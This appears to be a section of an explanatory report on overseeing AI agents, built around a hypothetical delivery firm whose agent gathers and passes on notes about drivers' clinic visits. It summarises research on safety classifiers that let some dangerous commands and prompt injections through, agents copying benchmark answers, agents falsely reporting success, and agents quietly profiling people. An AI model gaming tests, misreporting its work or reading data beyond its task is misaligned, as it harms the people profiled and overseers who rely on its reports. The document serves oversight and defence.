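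The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that the classifier is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries more about indirect prompt injection and wants more independent evidence on it. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, an outside company tried 720 such attacks on three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the result is more informative about the models than about the classifier. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

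For the delivery firm, Willison's approach looks better where it is practical. A classifier that blocks 89% of attempts to change a parcel's weight is less useful than a weight field the agent cannot edit. The classifier would probably also have missed the note about driver 83. In Anthropic's design, edits to files in the project folder skip the classifier because users can review and reverse them later, and saving a note looks much like any other edit.

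### A safety lead for teams of agents

If the firm runs an agent at each depot, a problem that affects several depots may be no agent's responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same jobs to single agents and to teams of nine, with one manager and eight programmers all running the same Claude model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

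The teams' programs caught fewer cases than those written by single agents. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 points lower with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. With two other models, the gap was five points or less. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix it when they found that it missed patients.

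On average across the models, naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. Having the manager write a safety specification raised it by 15 points, and doing both raised it by 32. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. On a second job, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the lead alone helped less consistently. The lead and the specification together brought four of the five models close to the single-agent result.

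Because the goals conflicted, catching more cases meant spending more. The lead agent changed which goal took priority but did not necessarily produce a better program. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models. At the delivery firm, a lead agent could overrule any depot's plan that cut into drivers' breaks, if the firm accepted more late parcels. A lead agent whose instructions covered only breaks would have no reason to object to a note about a clinic.

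### Records of what the agent did

Without records, the firm could not find out how the manager learned about the clinic. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent emails a customer too much information, and sets out five conditions for a proper investigation. Investigators must be able to recover each action, follow the task from start to finish, check what the agent did against a policy, trace it to the component responsible, and trust that nobody has altered the evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging inputs, tool calls, results and the model's reasoning, including plans it rejected.

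A log that complete would become a second surveillance file, because it would copy every van position the agent looked up and any speculation about the drivers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agentic AI, suggests recording hashes of each tool's inputs and outputs. A hash is a short code computed from the data, which can later show whether a stored copy has changed. But reviewers who have only hashes cannot read what the agent sent, so they would struggle to notice a new function.

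A reasonable compromise would be for the firm to keep the full text for perhaps two weeks, readable only by someone who does not manage drivers, and then keep only a summary of which kinds of data went to which recipients. The summary matters because a manager who asks once a month who is likely to leave would appear at most once in any two-week log. Amazon's difficulties in France suggest that a firm should be able to justify how long it keeps the full text.

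### Reviewing an agent after a change

A new model, tool or source of data can give an agent abilities that nobody has assessed. Teams can catch old faults that return by rerunning saved tests after each change. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a company's system that turns each known fault into an automatic check. These tests cannot target faults that nobody has seen yet, so reviewers should also ask what the change makes possible.

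Risk tiering is a structured way to approach that question. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions. The table applies this method to a cautious version of the delivery agent, which receives only averages for each address and loses its memory every evening. The firm then connects it to staff records, including absences and medical notes, so it can plan around drivers' availability.

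| Dimension | Before | After | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 | The dispatcher can step in but does not approve everything |
| Decision scope | 2 | 2 | It decides for the whole dispatch function |
| Temporal coupling | 2 | 2 | One reassignment affects the next |
| Action authority | 2 | 2 | It changes records but cannot spend money |
| System reach | 2 | 2 | It uses several of the firm's systems |
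| Blast radius | 2 | 2 | A mistake affects a department |
| Persistence | 2 | 2 | Its memory lasts for one day |
| Reversibility | 2 | 2 | Parcels can come back, but messages cannot |
| Control authority | 1 | 1 | It supervises no other agents |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | **3** | Health data is regulated |
| Aggregation risk | 2 | **3** | It can combine months of absences with rounds |
| Data egress paths | 2 | 2 | It sends data only to dispatch and drivers |
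| **Average** | **1.92** | **2.08** | |
| **Tier** | **2** | **3** | |

The average score hardly changes, but any score of 3, or full autonomy, puts an agent in the top tier. Tier 2 calls for measures such as limits on behaviour, an off-switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 adds outside validation, continuous monitoring and possibly board approval. A firm that sees this before connecting the records may decide that the agent doesn't need them.

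Under the rules Liu and colleagues published, the average score never helps separate low-risk from medium-risk agents, although they say it does. An agent is low risk only if every score is 1, and then the average is always 1. In practice, the highest score determines the tier. This means a dozen low scores can't offset one serious problem, but it also makes the result very sensitive to the scorer's judgement. A stricter scorer might count the outside traffic feed as a third-party system, or customers' addresses as regulated data. The agent would then have been in tier 3 from the start, and connecting the medical notes would not have changed its tier.

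The method also assesses an agent at only one point in time, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It would prompt a review when the firm connected the staff records, but not if the original agent slowly filled a memory file with notes on drivers, because nobody had changed the product.

### Stopping and undoing

An off-switch limits damage when other safeguards fail, and a good one has settings between on and off. *SoK* recommends that when something looks wrong, operators pause the tools that change things, let the agent continue only in simulation, withdraw its passwords and preserve the record for investigation. It also recommends regular practice. At the delivery firm, dispatchers should practice finishing an afternoon's work without the agent, because a dispatcher who can't do that will hesitate to stop it.

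Some of an agent's effects remain after the firm stops it. The firm can delete the note about the clinic, but the manager will still remember it. The firm also controls only its own systems. Reid and colleagues distinguish cases in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which several organisations' agents interact. Switching off the delivery agent does not cancel vans it has already booked through another company's agent.

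### What developers disclose

A buyer who wants to know which of these safeguards a product has, and how well they work, may find little public information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. The researchers looked for eight kinds of public information about each agent's safety and its evaluation, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries.

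Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and 23 agents had no information about outside testing. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had safety reports on the agent itself rather than on the underlying model. Information was scarcest for business platforms, which a delivery firm would probably buy, with 66% of their entries empty. Customers often have to set up the safeguards on these platforms themselves.

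Twenty of the agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none, although they could run by themselves. Some business platforms seemed to offer only a switch that stops every agent at once.

Staufer and colleagues recorded what companies published and did not test the products, so a company with an empty entry may have done good work that it did not publish. Only four companies sent substantive comments on their entries. The data is also almost a year old, and some developers have published more since. Still, customers cannot rely on undisclosed tests, so much of the checking is left to the firms that use the agents.

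### Looking for unplanned functions

A report by the American standards agency NIST (2026), based on three workshops and a review of research, records repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after release. For each kind of task, a firm can begin by comparing the data the agent read with the data the task needed, and the people or files that received something with those that should have. The table shows three entries from the delivery agent's log.

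| Task | Data needed | Data read | Expected recipient | Actual recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan tomorrow's routes | Address averages, parcel weights, van capacity | The same | Dispatch system | Dispatch system |
| Reduce lateness in the south | Address averages, traffic | Those, and six weeks of driver 83's stops | Dispatch system | Dispatch system and a memory file |
| Tell the manager why southern rounds run late | Lateness for each round | Notes on drivers 83 and 112 | The manager | The manager |

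The second entry fails both comparisons, weeks before the manager learns anything. The third has the correct recipient but the wrong information, so a reviewer has to look at the two together. Lin and colleagues' test would pass this entry because it counts only data sent to someone outside the user's side. To protect employees, a firm also has to check what goes to managers and into the agent's own memory.

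Someone should fill in the "data needed" column before looking at the log, because afterwards almost anything the agent read can seem useful. Reviewers should also look at what people ask the agent, such as the manager's monthly question about who might leave.

These comparisons depend on a person having some idea of what to look for. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, offer a way to find behaviour that nobody has thought of. Their software summarises each action, places similar actions close together on a map and highlights areas where one group of runs differs from the others:

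$$\Delta_g(x)=f_g(x)-\text{average of } f_{g'}(x)\text{ over the other groups},$$

where $f_g(x)$ is how densely group $g$'s actions cluster around point $x$. A person then reads examples from the highlighted areas. On a coding benchmark, this revealed that agents were copying the answers from old versions of the code. After the organisers fixed the flaw, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. In a similar case on another benchmark, an AI judge had called the copying routine until the researchers gave it more information about the task. The method reached a first confirmed problem with 6 to 23 times less reading than random sampling.

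The delivery firm could compare depots, or the weeks before and after a new model. These comparisons would miss a function that every depot's agent had from the first day, because no group would stand out. Random sampling is still useful because it can find such a function. If 2% of runs involved profiling a driver, a reviewer would need to read about 150 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing one.

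Some failures leave few visible signs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) explains that when an agent leaves out a step, the rest of its run looks like ordinary work. The paper also cites a test of AI judges on runs in which agents wrongly reported success. Given one such run and one real success, the best judge would have picked out the false one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Dar warns that agents' behaviour drifts, so a reviewer who sorts new runs into old categories may also overlook what has changed.

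### How much usefulness to give up

Safeguards also stop useful work. For example, limiting the delivery agent to address averages will make some parcels late. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes than those who do not, though more enthusiastic users may have been more productive anyway.

The right strictness depends on what a mistake would cost. If wrongly blocking an action costs $C$ and wrongly allowing it costs $L$, blocking is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above

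$$\frac{C}{C+L}.$$

One setting for the whole agent is a poor choice because some mistakes do far more harm than others. Suppose wrongly blocking an action costs the firm $2 of a dispatcher's time. If a misplaced parcel costs $10, the agent should go ahead unless the chance of a mistake exceeds about 17%. If disclosing a driver's medical visits does $2,000 worth of harm, the firm should block any message with more than a 0.1% chance of disclosing them. These figures are invented, and the harm to a driver is hard to price, especially for a firm that does not bear it. But the firm can let the agent move parcels fairly freely while keeping it from sending managers anything about a named driver.
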